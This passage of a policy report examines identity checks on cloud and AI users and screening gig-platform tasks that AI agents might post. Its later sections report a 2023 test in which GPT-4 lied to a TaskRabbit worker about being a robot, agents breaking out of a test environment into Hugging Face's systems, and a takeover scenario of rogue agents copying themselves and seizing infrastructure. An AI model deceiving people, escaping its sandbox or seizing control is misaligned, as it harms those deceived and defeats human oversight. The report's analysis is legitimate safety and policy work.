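The second part would require providers to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in training a large AI model useful to hackers. The report would give the computing power and dates of the training run, describe the model, and list the customer's security practices and past breaches. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would count as knowing about such training if it was aware of a high probability that it was occurring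 or would occur, so it could not escape the duty by avoiding the facts. The Commerce Department could also order providers to close or refuse accounts that it linked to hacking.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defended the draft by comparing it with customer checks in other industries, which help firms notice fraud, theft and support for terrorism.

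The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* is not law. The AGORA database still listed it as "proposed" in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finished or withdrawn it since. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training but left his own 2021 order in place.

### What the industry and other governments objected to

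The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized internet firms, told the department that its definition of cloud services had no coherent scope. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* (Slack, Duffy and colleagues) notes that the definition included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and the services that translate web addresses into numbers. Nobody can train an AI model on either. The definition also included proxy services, which relay a customer's traffic and hide where it comes from. Both hackers and people avoiding censorship use proxies.

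The i2Coalition also complained that the draft did not define an adequate identity programme. This may be the more serious objection, because banks that were unsure what regulators wanted tended to refuse customers. BSA, a larger software group, also asked for changes to the programme, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024).

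The department asked companies to estimate what the checks would cost. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 100,000 foreign accounts, an automatic check costs $1, and 3% of customers also need a $30 review by an employee. The total is $190,000, or an average of $1.90 per account, but each customer who needs a review costs $31. If that customer rents a small server for $5 a month, of which $1 is profit, the provider needs 31 months to earn the money back. The provider again has a financial reason to turn away small customers with unusual documents.

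The checks would also affect Americans to some extent, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone for some information. A card number or an internet address can suggest that a customer is foreign but can't prove it. American constitutional law would probably not stop the government from obtaining these basic customer records.

A group of French AI experts also warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow AI development in other countries. Allison and Triolo add that providers can see how much computing a customer uses, but would have to rely on the customer to describe its model, its safety tests and its past breaches, and a hostile customer could lie.

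### Newer rules on remote access to AI chips

While the draft was still unfinished, the government turned to the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not legally buy, which had worried Egan and Heim. The gap existed because the department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

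The Remote Access Security Act, one of two bills Congress has considered, would let the department regulate remote access in the same way as exports. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and at the end of July was still waiting for a Senate vote, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The bill does not require identity checks, and the department would decide later whom to restrict. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that industry expects stricter checks, higher costs and privacy problems.

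The second bill, the Cloud Security Act (June 2026), would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). These reports would resemble suspicious activity reports, but companies would have no legal duty to file them.

One of the Senate bill's aims relates fairly closely to the problem of misaligned AI. MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount* lists training systems "designed to evade human oversight" among the activities that the Remote Access Security Act is meant to prevent. But this describes someone who builds such a system on purpose. Developers of a misaligned AI may not know that it evades oversight, and would then pass any check on their intentions.

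In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, the department made customer checks a condition of licences for certain chip exports to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from eight places, including Russia, Iran and China.

A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. Those that already provided that much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.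 The rule exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

This rule is an interim one, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

### Checking every account or only the largest users

The 2024 draft and the November rule would affect very different numbers of people. Allison and Triolo write that millions of companies use the big cloud providers, but that officials could describe the AI reports as affecting only "a handful of foreign companies" at first. If "millions" means at least two million and "a handful" means at most 20, a check on every account would affect at least 100,000 times as many customers as the AI reports would. Twenty foreign customers is probably an overestimate, because the research group Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained at the scale of GPT-4 by mid-2025, and several came from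 the same companies.

The November rule sets its limit in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000, added up across all the chips that serve the restricted companies in one data centre or several linked ones. One of the tests for a controlled chip starts at a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), so 2,500 chips that just meet that test would reach the limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach it. Renting 760 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million, so no student or one-person business would come near the limit.

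A high limit on licences doesn't guarantee that small customers face no questions, because a data centre has to know which customers are Chinese-owned before it can add up their computing. It already knows how much each customer is using, so it could ask about ownership only when a customer rents, say, 20 chips or more, which would spare nearly everyone. But this might break the rules if regulators count many small Chinese customers together.

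Like Egan and Heim's threshold, this limit would miss a misaligned agent that runs on one rented server. A check on every account would give the provider the name of the agent's operator or of someone who had lent the agent their name.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

AI companies can see more than cloud companies because they run the models and can read users' requests. Some now also want to know who their users are.

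In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that build products on its models. Before an organisation can use some advanced models and features, one person must verify their identity with a government ID from a country that OpenAI supports. The people who use the organisation's apps are not checked. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organisations would not be eligible. On its help page, OpenAI blamed "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its usage policies. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI might also want to stop rivals from copying its models, after reports that OpenAI was investigating a group linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

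Anthropic may ask individual users of its chatbot, Claude, to verify their identity. The checks began in April 2026, and a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July covers the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a user may see the request when accessing "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user has to photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anyone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

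In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the company's spokesperson described the July policy more narrowly. He said it applied to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Both descriptions could be accurate if he meant only the new part of the policy. Users who read the help page still can't tell which capabilities will trigger an ID request.

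An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them in Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or train its models on them. Courts and police can obtain the images through legal process. The July policy also covers a template of the user's facial geometry, a set of measurements that software can compare with other faces.

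Press reports often run several purposes together. They call for different facts about the user:

| Purpose | What the company needs to know | How it applies here |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Whether the user is at least 18 | Anthropic bans users under 18, and its July policy covers age checks |
| Abuse | Who is behind a flagged account, or whether the company has banned that person before | The main reason both companies give |
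| Location and export rules | Where the customer is and who owns it | Anthropic bans accounts created in places it does not serve. The November rule covers chips and data centres, not chatbot accounts |
| AI agents | Who operates the agent | Neither company's explanation mentions agents that hire people |

The first purpose doesn't require a name. A digital driving licence can prove that its holder is over 18 without revealing anything else. Yet Anthropic refuses digital IDs, which are the kind best suited to proving a single fact. It may have practical reasons, since digital IDs vary considerably between countries and some may be easy to fake.

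The companies' best argument, as with cloud checks, is that users may be worse off without them. Without a check, Anthropic might have to suspend a flagged account or withhold a risky capability from everybody. OpenAI similarly argues that verification lets it keep offering advanced models to most developers. This is a good argument for checking people who want something unusually dangerous, but it is weaker for "routine" checks, because the user has not asked for anything the company would otherwise refuse.

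### Who can't comply

Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but not temporary paper documents, and its current requirements exclude expired IDs. A refugee whose only ID is a temporary paper permit would fail, as would someone whose only photo ID is a passport that expired last month. Anthropic offers several attempts and a help form. It says most failures come from problems like a badly lit photo, which are easy to fix, but another attempt won't help people who lack an accepted document.

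A person can use an ID to verify only one organisation with OpenAI every 90 days. A freelance programmer who sets up accounts for three small clients therefore could not verify all of them at once with her own ID, and might have to ask the clients for theirs.

Most people who lose an AI account can use a different company's chatbot the same day. The loss matters more to a developer whose product depends on one model.

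### Stolen documents

Users also have to trust that nobody will steal their documents. In June 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, an Israeli firm that verified users for companies including TikTok, Uber and X, had left an employee's login details exposed online for more than a year. These details gave access to people's names, dates of birth and document numbers, along with links to images of the documents. AU10TIX said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

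In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers might have obtained government ID photos of about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. The users had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age. The support company, 5CA, denied that hackers had broken into its own systems.

The Discord case complicates the argument for better appeals, because an employee can't review a disputed ID without seeing it. If the image is stolen, the victim can replace a passport but can't change the face it shows. Anthropic's staff view images on Persona's platform without copying them, which reduces the number of places where a thief could find them but leaves many images with one firm that works for many companies. Deleting each image as soon as the appeal ends would help more.

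TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some Claude users were already worried about what would happen to their data.

### Researchers and small companies abroad

A student in Nairobi who rents one AI chip for a weekend to test a translation model would use far too little computing power for the November rule to apply to her. Under the 2024 draft, the provider would have to verify her identity because she is foreign, while an American student running the same experiment would at most have to show that he was American. If she bought her computing time from a Kenyan reseller of an American service, the reseller would have to set up its own identity programme and might decide that serving students was not worth the expense.

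The checks could also favour big providers over small ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which had about two-thirds of a $180 billion market in 2024, could spread the cost of a compliance department over many more customers than the i2Coalition's members could.

The November rule creates a similar imbalance between countries. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department fears that companies there will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same city does not. Researchers in São Paulo could then have fewer local providers or pay higher prices, even though no one checks their identity. The rule is only a few weeks old,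 so the size of this effect is not yet known.

### Models that no company can check

Users who don't want to show an ID can instead use open-weight models, AI models whose developers publish the numbers that make them work so that anyone can download and run them. The developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy or close their account. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. They are less capable than the leading closed models but good enough for much ordinary work, including writing job descriptions and answering messages from applicants.

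There is little evidence on how many people switch to open models because of identity checks. A rise in downloads wouldn't prove that the checks were the cause, because people also choose open models for their price and the freedom to modify them. But the people with the strongest reason to switch include those the checks are meant to find. If they leave along with some users who value their privacy, the AI company can no longer see what either group does, and the users who remain are mostly people it had little need to check.

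Some checks can still be useful when people run open-weight models. The largest models need several expensive chips, which most people would have to rent, so a cloud company might still learn who was running them. Small ones run on a laptop, so an agent built on one would have no account with an AI or cloud company. It would still need an account to hire somebody on a gig platform, though, and the platform could ask who operates it.

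## Would screening find AI proxies?

A platform that knows who operates an agent still has to notice when one of the agent's jobs is harmful. The most direct evidence on whether platforms could do this comes from Mehta and Deshkumar, who tried seven simple screening rules on 303 RentAHuman postings. The rules flagged 52, and only one of those was harmless. But about one posting in six on the site was abusive. Jobs for a misaligned AI would presumably be far rarer, so a larger share of a screen's flags would be wrong.

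### The test on RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every publicly visible posting on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the site opened. The site's servers label each account by how it connects, so the researchers could tell that 99 postings came in through software, 52 through a programming interface and 47 through a connection designed for AI agents. The true number could be higher, because a program can also operate a web page. But AI systems may not have written all 99, since people can use the same channels.

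Software almost certainly ran some of the accounts. One posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Another hired people to phone a public library to check its opening hours, and told them to send the answer to an address that works only on the poster's own computer.

Two researchers then read all 303 postings separately and marked each as relevant to security or not. Their agreement scored 0.86, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed about 24 postings and talked these through. If they still couldn't agree, they counted the posting as harmless. They also sorted the abusive postings into six kinds:

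| Kind of abuse | Postings |
|---|---|
| Scouting places or people, or checking facts on the ground | 12 |
| Creating or buying accounts | 8 |
| Buying followers and comments | 5 |
| Collecting referral bonuses from financial sites | 5 |
| Impersonating somebody at work | 4 |
| Getting hold of login codes | 1 |

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules only after labelling the postings. The rule that flagged the most postings looked for jobs offering low pay to many workers. It flagged 35, including the one harmless posting. Another flagged 18 that moved contact or payment off the site. The other five looked for wording about new accounts, shared passwords, login codes, impersonation or social-media follows, and none of them flagged a harmless posting.

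### One error in 52, or one in 252

Mehta and Deshkumar report a false-positive rate of less than 2%, based on one wrong flag out of 52 (1.9%). This is the share of flagged postings that were harmless. To estimate how many honest posters it would bother, a platform needs the share of harmless postings that the rules flag, which was one in 252, or 0.4%.

Even an error rate of 0.4% is probably too low. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules knowing what the abusive postings looked like, then tested them on the same postings. The rules caught every abusive posting in the sample, which is unlikely to happen with new ones. The researchers also left obvious spam and test postings out of the error count. With only one error among 252 postings, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2% because of chance alone.

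The labels were not fully independent of the rules either. After the rules flagged two postings that one coder had considered borderline, the researchers reviewed them and decided both were abusive. If they had called both harmless, the rules would have made three errors and flagged 1.2% of harmless postings.

The counts also don't match. The six kinds of abuse add up to 35 postings, but Mehta and Deshkumar report that the rules caught 51 abusive ones, and they don't explain the difference. If only 35 were abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags were wrong, and the rules flagged at least 6% of harmless postings.

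"Abusive" is too strong a word for some of the 35 postings. The coders included the calls to the library and an agent's request for a cold drink to be delivered in Barcelona, because they were judging what somebody could do with such a service. That is a reasonable way to study a new threat, but a platform that blocked postings on the same basis would stop some harmless errands and count those blocks as successes.

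*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later study of the same site, examined what 779 job listings required of workers, such as photos or proof of identity. Two coders read the listings without seeing the software's answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The coders found 241 listings that asked for proof of identity, of which the keyword rules had found only 25 (10.4%). The rules also flagged 169 listings as asking for proof of location, and 120 of those flags were wrong. The study measured demands on workers, not abuse, and used the rules only as a rough check, but its results show that keyword rules can miss most of what human readers find.

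The abusive postings in February were also unusually easy to catch, as several openly asked for accounts in bulk or for discretion about an impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the low error rate to this crudeness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, says the study needs repeating on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises from it.

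None of the 303 postings is known to have served a misaligned AI, so the test measured how well the rules catch crude fraud. Nobody has measured how well they would catch a job for an AI proxy.

### Fifty hits and 40,000 false alarms

The effect of rarity is easiest to see with numbers. These are assumptions, apart from the 0.4%, which comes from the RentAHuman test:

- A large platform handles 10 million tasks a year.
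- 100 of them serve a misaligned AI.
- The screen catches half of those 100.
- It also flags 0.4% of harmless tasks.

The screen catches 50 of the 100 dangerous tasks. It also flags 0.4% of the other 9,999,900 tasks, or about 40,000. So about one flag in 800 is correct.

With the same 0.4% error rate, 98% of the flags on RentAHuman were correct. Harmful tasks made up about 17% of that sample but make up 0.001% of the tasks in this example, so harmless tasks produce nearly all the flags here, even though the screen is no worse.

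The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Dangerous tasks caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40,000 | 1 in 800 |
| The screen catches all 100 | 100 | 40,000 | 1 in 400 |
| It catches only 22 | 22 | 40,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| It flags 0.04% of harmless tasks | 50 | 4,000 | 1 in 81 |
| It flags 2% of harmless tasks | 50 | 200,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
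| There are 1,000 dangerous tasks | 500 | 40,000 | 1 in 81 |
| The platform screens only 100,000 high-risk tasks, which include 50 of the dangerous ones | 25 | 400 | 1 in 17 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the share of correct flags about tenfold, while catching every dangerous task would only double it. For half the flags to be correct, the screen could flag no more than one in 200,000 harmless tasks.

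The row with 22 catches uses the catch rate of a working moderation system. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels of posts on the social network Bluesky with the network's own moderation. About 84% of the network's flags were right, but it caught only 22% of harmful posts. Social-media posts differ from job descriptions, so this rate doesn't predict what a gig platform would catch, but it suggests that catching half is an ambitious assumption.

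Screening only high-risk tasks helps most, but in the last row the platform catches 25 dangerous tasks instead of 50, because the other half are outside the high-risk group. The platform also has to know which tasks are high-risk. Screening jobs that look like an agent's work would not narrow the target much. YeckehZaare found that 75% of listings from accounts labelled as agents or bots involved physical-world action, proof of location or repeated check-ins, compared with 55% of listings from accounts labelled as human. A platform that picked out those listings would have flagged 428, only 54 of them from agents or bots. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats the difference as a hypothesis.

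### What a false alarm costs

A screen that is right about one flag in 800 may still be workable, depending on what the platform does with a flag. If an employee spends ten minutes on each of the 40,050 flags, the work takes about 6,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs. At $30 an hour that is $200,000, or two cents per task. Most posters would notice only a short delay. When a project looks doubtful, Toloka already sends the poster recommendations for fixing it before launch.

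If each flag closes an account, the platform shuts out up to 40,000 honest posters a year to stop 50 dangerous tasks. Banks tend to close accounts that are expensive to investigate, which is a reason to expect some platforms to do the same.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they clear 95% of the false alarms and recognise 80% of the dangerous tasks, the platform blocks 40 dangerous tasks and 2,000 harmless ones. About one blocked task in 51 is then dangerous, which is a big improvement. But 80% is hard to achieve when reviewers see 800 harmless tasks for each dangerous one, especially if the dangerous one is an ordinary request for a photograph. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends experiments on whether supervisors notice planted errors and how fatigue affects them. A platform could run the same experiments by slipping test tasks into its reviewers' queue.

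The example leaves out ordinary fraud. A real screen would catch much of it, and that alone might justify the four salaries. But the platform could not tell from the screen which of the fraudulent jobs, if any, came from a misaligned AI.

### What the screener can see

AI models can read a job description far better than keyword rules can. Terac's *Opportunity Policy* describes an AI screen on a site for paid research tasks. Before each task launches, the software evaluates what participants will see: the description, instructions, links and questions for applicants. It should make fewer silly mistakes than a rule that reacts to a word like "account".

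However, a better reader can't find information that isn't in the text. When Priya, the student in the earlier example, agreed to photograph an office entrance, nothing in the job description revealed that other workers were watching the same person. A screener who saw only what Priya saw couldn't have known about them either.

The review of AI agents therefore concludes that task filters must consider combinations of steps that look harmless separately. Checking combinations could produce much stronger evidence, since three unconnected posters rarely want photographs of the same door in the same week, but it also creates many more chances for error. A city with 1,000 tasks in a week has about 500,000 possible pairs. A platform with 10 million tasks a year has about 10,000 groups of that size, and so about 5 billion pairs. If one harmless pair in a million looks suspicious, the platform gets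 5,000 false alarms a year from pairs alone.

### How useful are suspicious activity reports?

Banks have run a similar search for financial crime for decades, and financial crime is much more common than AI proxies are likely to be. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

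Nobody knows what share of the SARs helped an investigation. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law-enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases. FinCEN therefore can't give banks comprehensive feedback on which reports were useful.

The available figures cover five FBI programmes listed by FinCEN, on financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational gangs. People under investigation in those programmes appeared in about 20,000 SARs filed during the year, or 0.4% of the total. Other agencies also use the reports, so the share across all agencies must be higher.

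The IRS's criminal division is the best-documented user of the reports and is enthusiastic about them. It searched them in 94% of its criminal cases (IRS, 2026). Almost 89% of its investigations had at least one report on the main suspect, and cases that used the reports ended in conviction 98% of the time. Over three years, those cases also produced more than $450 million in forfeited assets and nearly $500 million for victims.

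These figures are weaker evidence than the IRS suggests. The 94% measures how often investigators search, not how often they find anything. Many honest businesses that handle cash also have filings, so some suspects would have one whatever they had done. The 89% would need to be compared with the figure for similar people who were not suspects, and the conviction rate with the rate in cases that used no filings.

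For AI proxies, the most relevant figure is the 11.7% of the division's investigations that began with a filing, because in those cases screening found somebody the investigators weren't already looking for. According to FinCEN, 89.3% of these began with a SAR. Applying that share to the 275 investigations in Anthony's testimony gives about 245, or one for roughly every 20,000 SARs filed in the country. This ratio understates the reports' value because it leaves out every other agency. Still, the reports seem to help investigators build cases more often than they reveal new suspects.

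Investigators get more from records when they already know what to look for. Under another American programme, authorities give financial firms the names of people they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the firms search for matching accounts. In 2025 authorities asked about 6,883 people or businesses and received 64,259 matches. Each search starts from evidence about a particular person or business, though a match doesn't prove guilt. A gig platform could do something similar after a crime by looking up who had posted jobs near a certain address that week.

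Narrower reporting has been hard to agree on. A GAO review found that investigators looked at only a small percentage of the cash reports. The unused reports also affect people who did nothing wrong. Raising the $10,000 threshold in line with inflation would have cut the number of these reports by at least 90% each year since 2014. The IRS wants to keep the current threshold because nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025 involved a suspect with a cash report for less than $20,000.

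### Pol's estimate and its weaknesses

Ronald Pol estimates in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the whole system of rules affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the sums behind this: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

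The $3 trillion figure is largely guesswork because criminals don't report their income, and Pol admits that the data are "poorly validated". But the conclusion doesn't depend much on that number. If criminals made $1 trillion, authorities would still be intercepting only 0.3% of it.

The $300 billion is also open to challenge as a measure of what the rules cost, because some of it presumably pays for identity checks and fraud detection that banks would want even if no law required them.

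Pol's measure, the amount of money seized, is more open to criticism than his arithmetic because it leaves out crimes that were prevented. A fraudster who can't get an account may give up or have to use slower, more expensive methods. A system that deterred nearly all money laundering would seize almost nothing, so it would look like a failure by this measure. An investigator may also need a report years after it was filed, and the amount seized may never reflect the report's part in the case.

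That defence is sound in principle, but its supporters have little evidence for it. Pol complains that the system has never had a measurable target for reducing crime, so nobody can say how much it deters. FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users found that 91% considered the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. However, FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's value, and frequent users of a database are likely to think well of it. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, tried several ways of assessing the American system and concluded that it "seems far from effective", while accepting that its effects are hard to measure. This seems about right. The evidence doesn't support the idea that copying the rules would find most AI proxies, though it also doesn't show that the rules achieve almost nothing.

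Deterrence may also work less well on AI proxies, because fear of prison could discourage only those who know they are helping an AI. A misaligned AI might avoid a platform that screens carefully, but it would then have a reason to look for help elsewhere.

Old records would be useful after an incident, as they are in tax cases. Investigators could use them to find the other workers an AI agent had hired and stop a plan that was still under way. The records would come too late to prevent any harm if the plan involved only one incident.

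### Moving to unchecked channels

Criminologists call it displacement when a check stops somebody in one place and that person carries on elsewhere. In the example with 10 million tasks, suppose the platform blocks all 50 tasks it catches, but 30 of the people who posted them find help through a channel that nobody checks. The screen has then prevented 20 tasks instead of 50, with the same 40,000 false alarms.

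Evidence from other markets suggests that blocking one channel often moves some of the activity elsewhere, but not all of it. For example, some money-transfer firms that lost their bank accounts turned to couriers. Critics of de-risking feared it would push so much business into cash and black markets that anti-money-laundering rules would end up helping money launderers, though Nance and colleagues doubt the more dramatic predictions. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research on anonymous online markets, which reliably reappeared after police closed them because people still wanted what they sold.

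RentAHuman's direct rivals would not have taken over much of its business in 2026. When YeckehZaare searched two similar sites in May, one had a single listing and the other had none, and by August they had four listings in total. But an AI agent can also use ordinary freelance sites, classified adverts and private messages, and no screen covers all of them.

A check that only moves harmful tasks elsewhere can still help if the alternative is slower, more expensive or less reliable. It can also make things worse, because a platform that keeps records would lose its record of the task. Honest people who dislike the checks may also leave for the unchecked channel, making it look less suspicious.

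A blocked poster can also stay on the same platform and try again. If the screen catches half of all dangerous tasks, a poster who tries three versions of a task has an 87.5% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.5³). But if a single confirmed hit suspends the operator, a plan that needs five different errands would get through only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Both figures assume that each task's chance of being caught is independent of the others, which is probably not true. If all five errands look ordinary, for example, the screen is likely to miss all five.

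### Why orders for DNA are easier to screen

Screening by companies that make DNA to order is a more encouraging comparison. Before making a genetic sequence that a laboratory has ordered, many of these companies compare it with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it resembles one of them, a specialist reviews the match and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence.

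This works better than screening errands for several reasons. The danger is largely in the product, so experts can list many of the worst items in advance. The customer can't conceal the sequence, because the company needs it to fill the order. Most customers are laboratories that can explain their research and name someone responsible for it. A delay of a few days inconveniences them but seldom costs anyone a week's rent.

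DNA screening isn't foolproof. Its list covers only known dangers, and better design tools may produce harmful sequences that don't closely resemble anything on it. Some companies may not screen at all, so screening elsewhere could displace orders to them. Screening also produces false alarms, because harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with dangerous ones. But a specialist reviewing a match has a specific sequence to examine, while someone reviewing a request for a photograph has nothing that definite.

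Some gig tasks can be checked against a list, as DNA orders are. The list could include requests for a verified bank account, a login code or somebody to attend a job interview under another person's name, since hardly anyone has a good reason to post them. In the RentAHuman test, the rules for account creation, login codes and impersonation flagged no harmless postings. A platform could add purchases of dangerous chemicals to the list and require the poster to explain the job before any worker sees it.

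Most errands can't go on such a list. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, suggests that customers send someone to "inspect a storefront, collect a package, or document an event". Either a misaligned AI or a shop owner on holiday might want any of these done.

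## Weighing known costs against an uncertain threat

A screen that misses many dangerous errands and holds up thousands of harmless ones could still be worth having if one of the errands it stopped would have led to a catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable figure for how likely that is. There is fairly good evidence that AI agents hire people and that agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes, but very little evidence of agents doing both at once.

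### Agents that post jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar found only hints of misaligned agents on RentAHuman, and could not rule out a person behind those accounts. They saw no sign that anyone had hijacked another person's agent. A posting is weak evidence that anyone did the job, since 35 of the 37 postings marked "completed" recorded no worker as hired.

Krook forecasts that agents "will soon" organise crimes through hired people. He supports this with scenarios and the existence of the platforms, but cites no case of an agent doing it.

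There is some reason to doubt the forecast. Human criminals have been able to hire unwitting strangers online for years, yet they seldom seem to run a whole plot that way, perhaps because workers get suspicious or botch the job. The main exception is money muling, where workers repeat one simple task. An AI agent might do better, since it could manage dozens of workers at once and would not get bored or careless, but nobody has shown that it would.

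### The TaskRabbit test

People often cite a 2023 experiment as proof that an AI system has already hired a person and lied to them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was testing whether an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, who asked half-jokingly whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

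People did much of the work, however. A researcher suggested hiring someone on TaskRabbit after another approach failed, though the lie seems to have been the model's own. The model could not use a web browser, so a researcher operated the site for it. The testers found that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help.

The test is therefore decent evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a worker once people had set up the hire, but poor evidence that a model would look for a worker unprompted. Current agents don't need the same help. At the San Francisco shop, an agent interviewed and hired staff, although it was doing what its operator wanted. Evaluators could learn more by repeating the 2023 test with a current agent that has its own browser and money, gets no hints, and is told not to involve anyone else.

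### Agents that act against instructions

The evidence that agents disobey has become much stronger since then. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI calls this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, which it ran with some safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an evaluation group that grew out of the team behind the TaskRabbit test, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

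After this incident, it is hard to argue that capable agents simply do as they are told. But these agents were trying to get a better test result and worked through computer systems, and Forlini's account does not mention any hired helpers. The incident is consistent with arguments for and against screening. A supporter could say that the agents used whatever was available and would have paid a person if that had been easier, while an opponent could say that agents this good at breaking into computers have less need of people.

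### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as somebody trying to stop the US military.

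A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that the chance of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that his call for a pause on improving training algorithms isn't widely shared.

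His estimate deserves attention because he has worked on this problem for years, at AI companies and as head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. But it is still one person's judgement, and it covers takeovers of every kind. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario as a swarm of rogue agents that takes control of its own company, copies itself outside it, takes over internet infrastructure and then overthrows the government. That summary doesn't include people hired to run errands, and a gig platform's passport check would do nothing to prevent most of the steps it describes.

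### The case for treating AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents the best-known opposing view. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different because no observation today can reveal whether it will happen.

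They also argue that organisations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ran red lights or stole from the shop, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something bigger.

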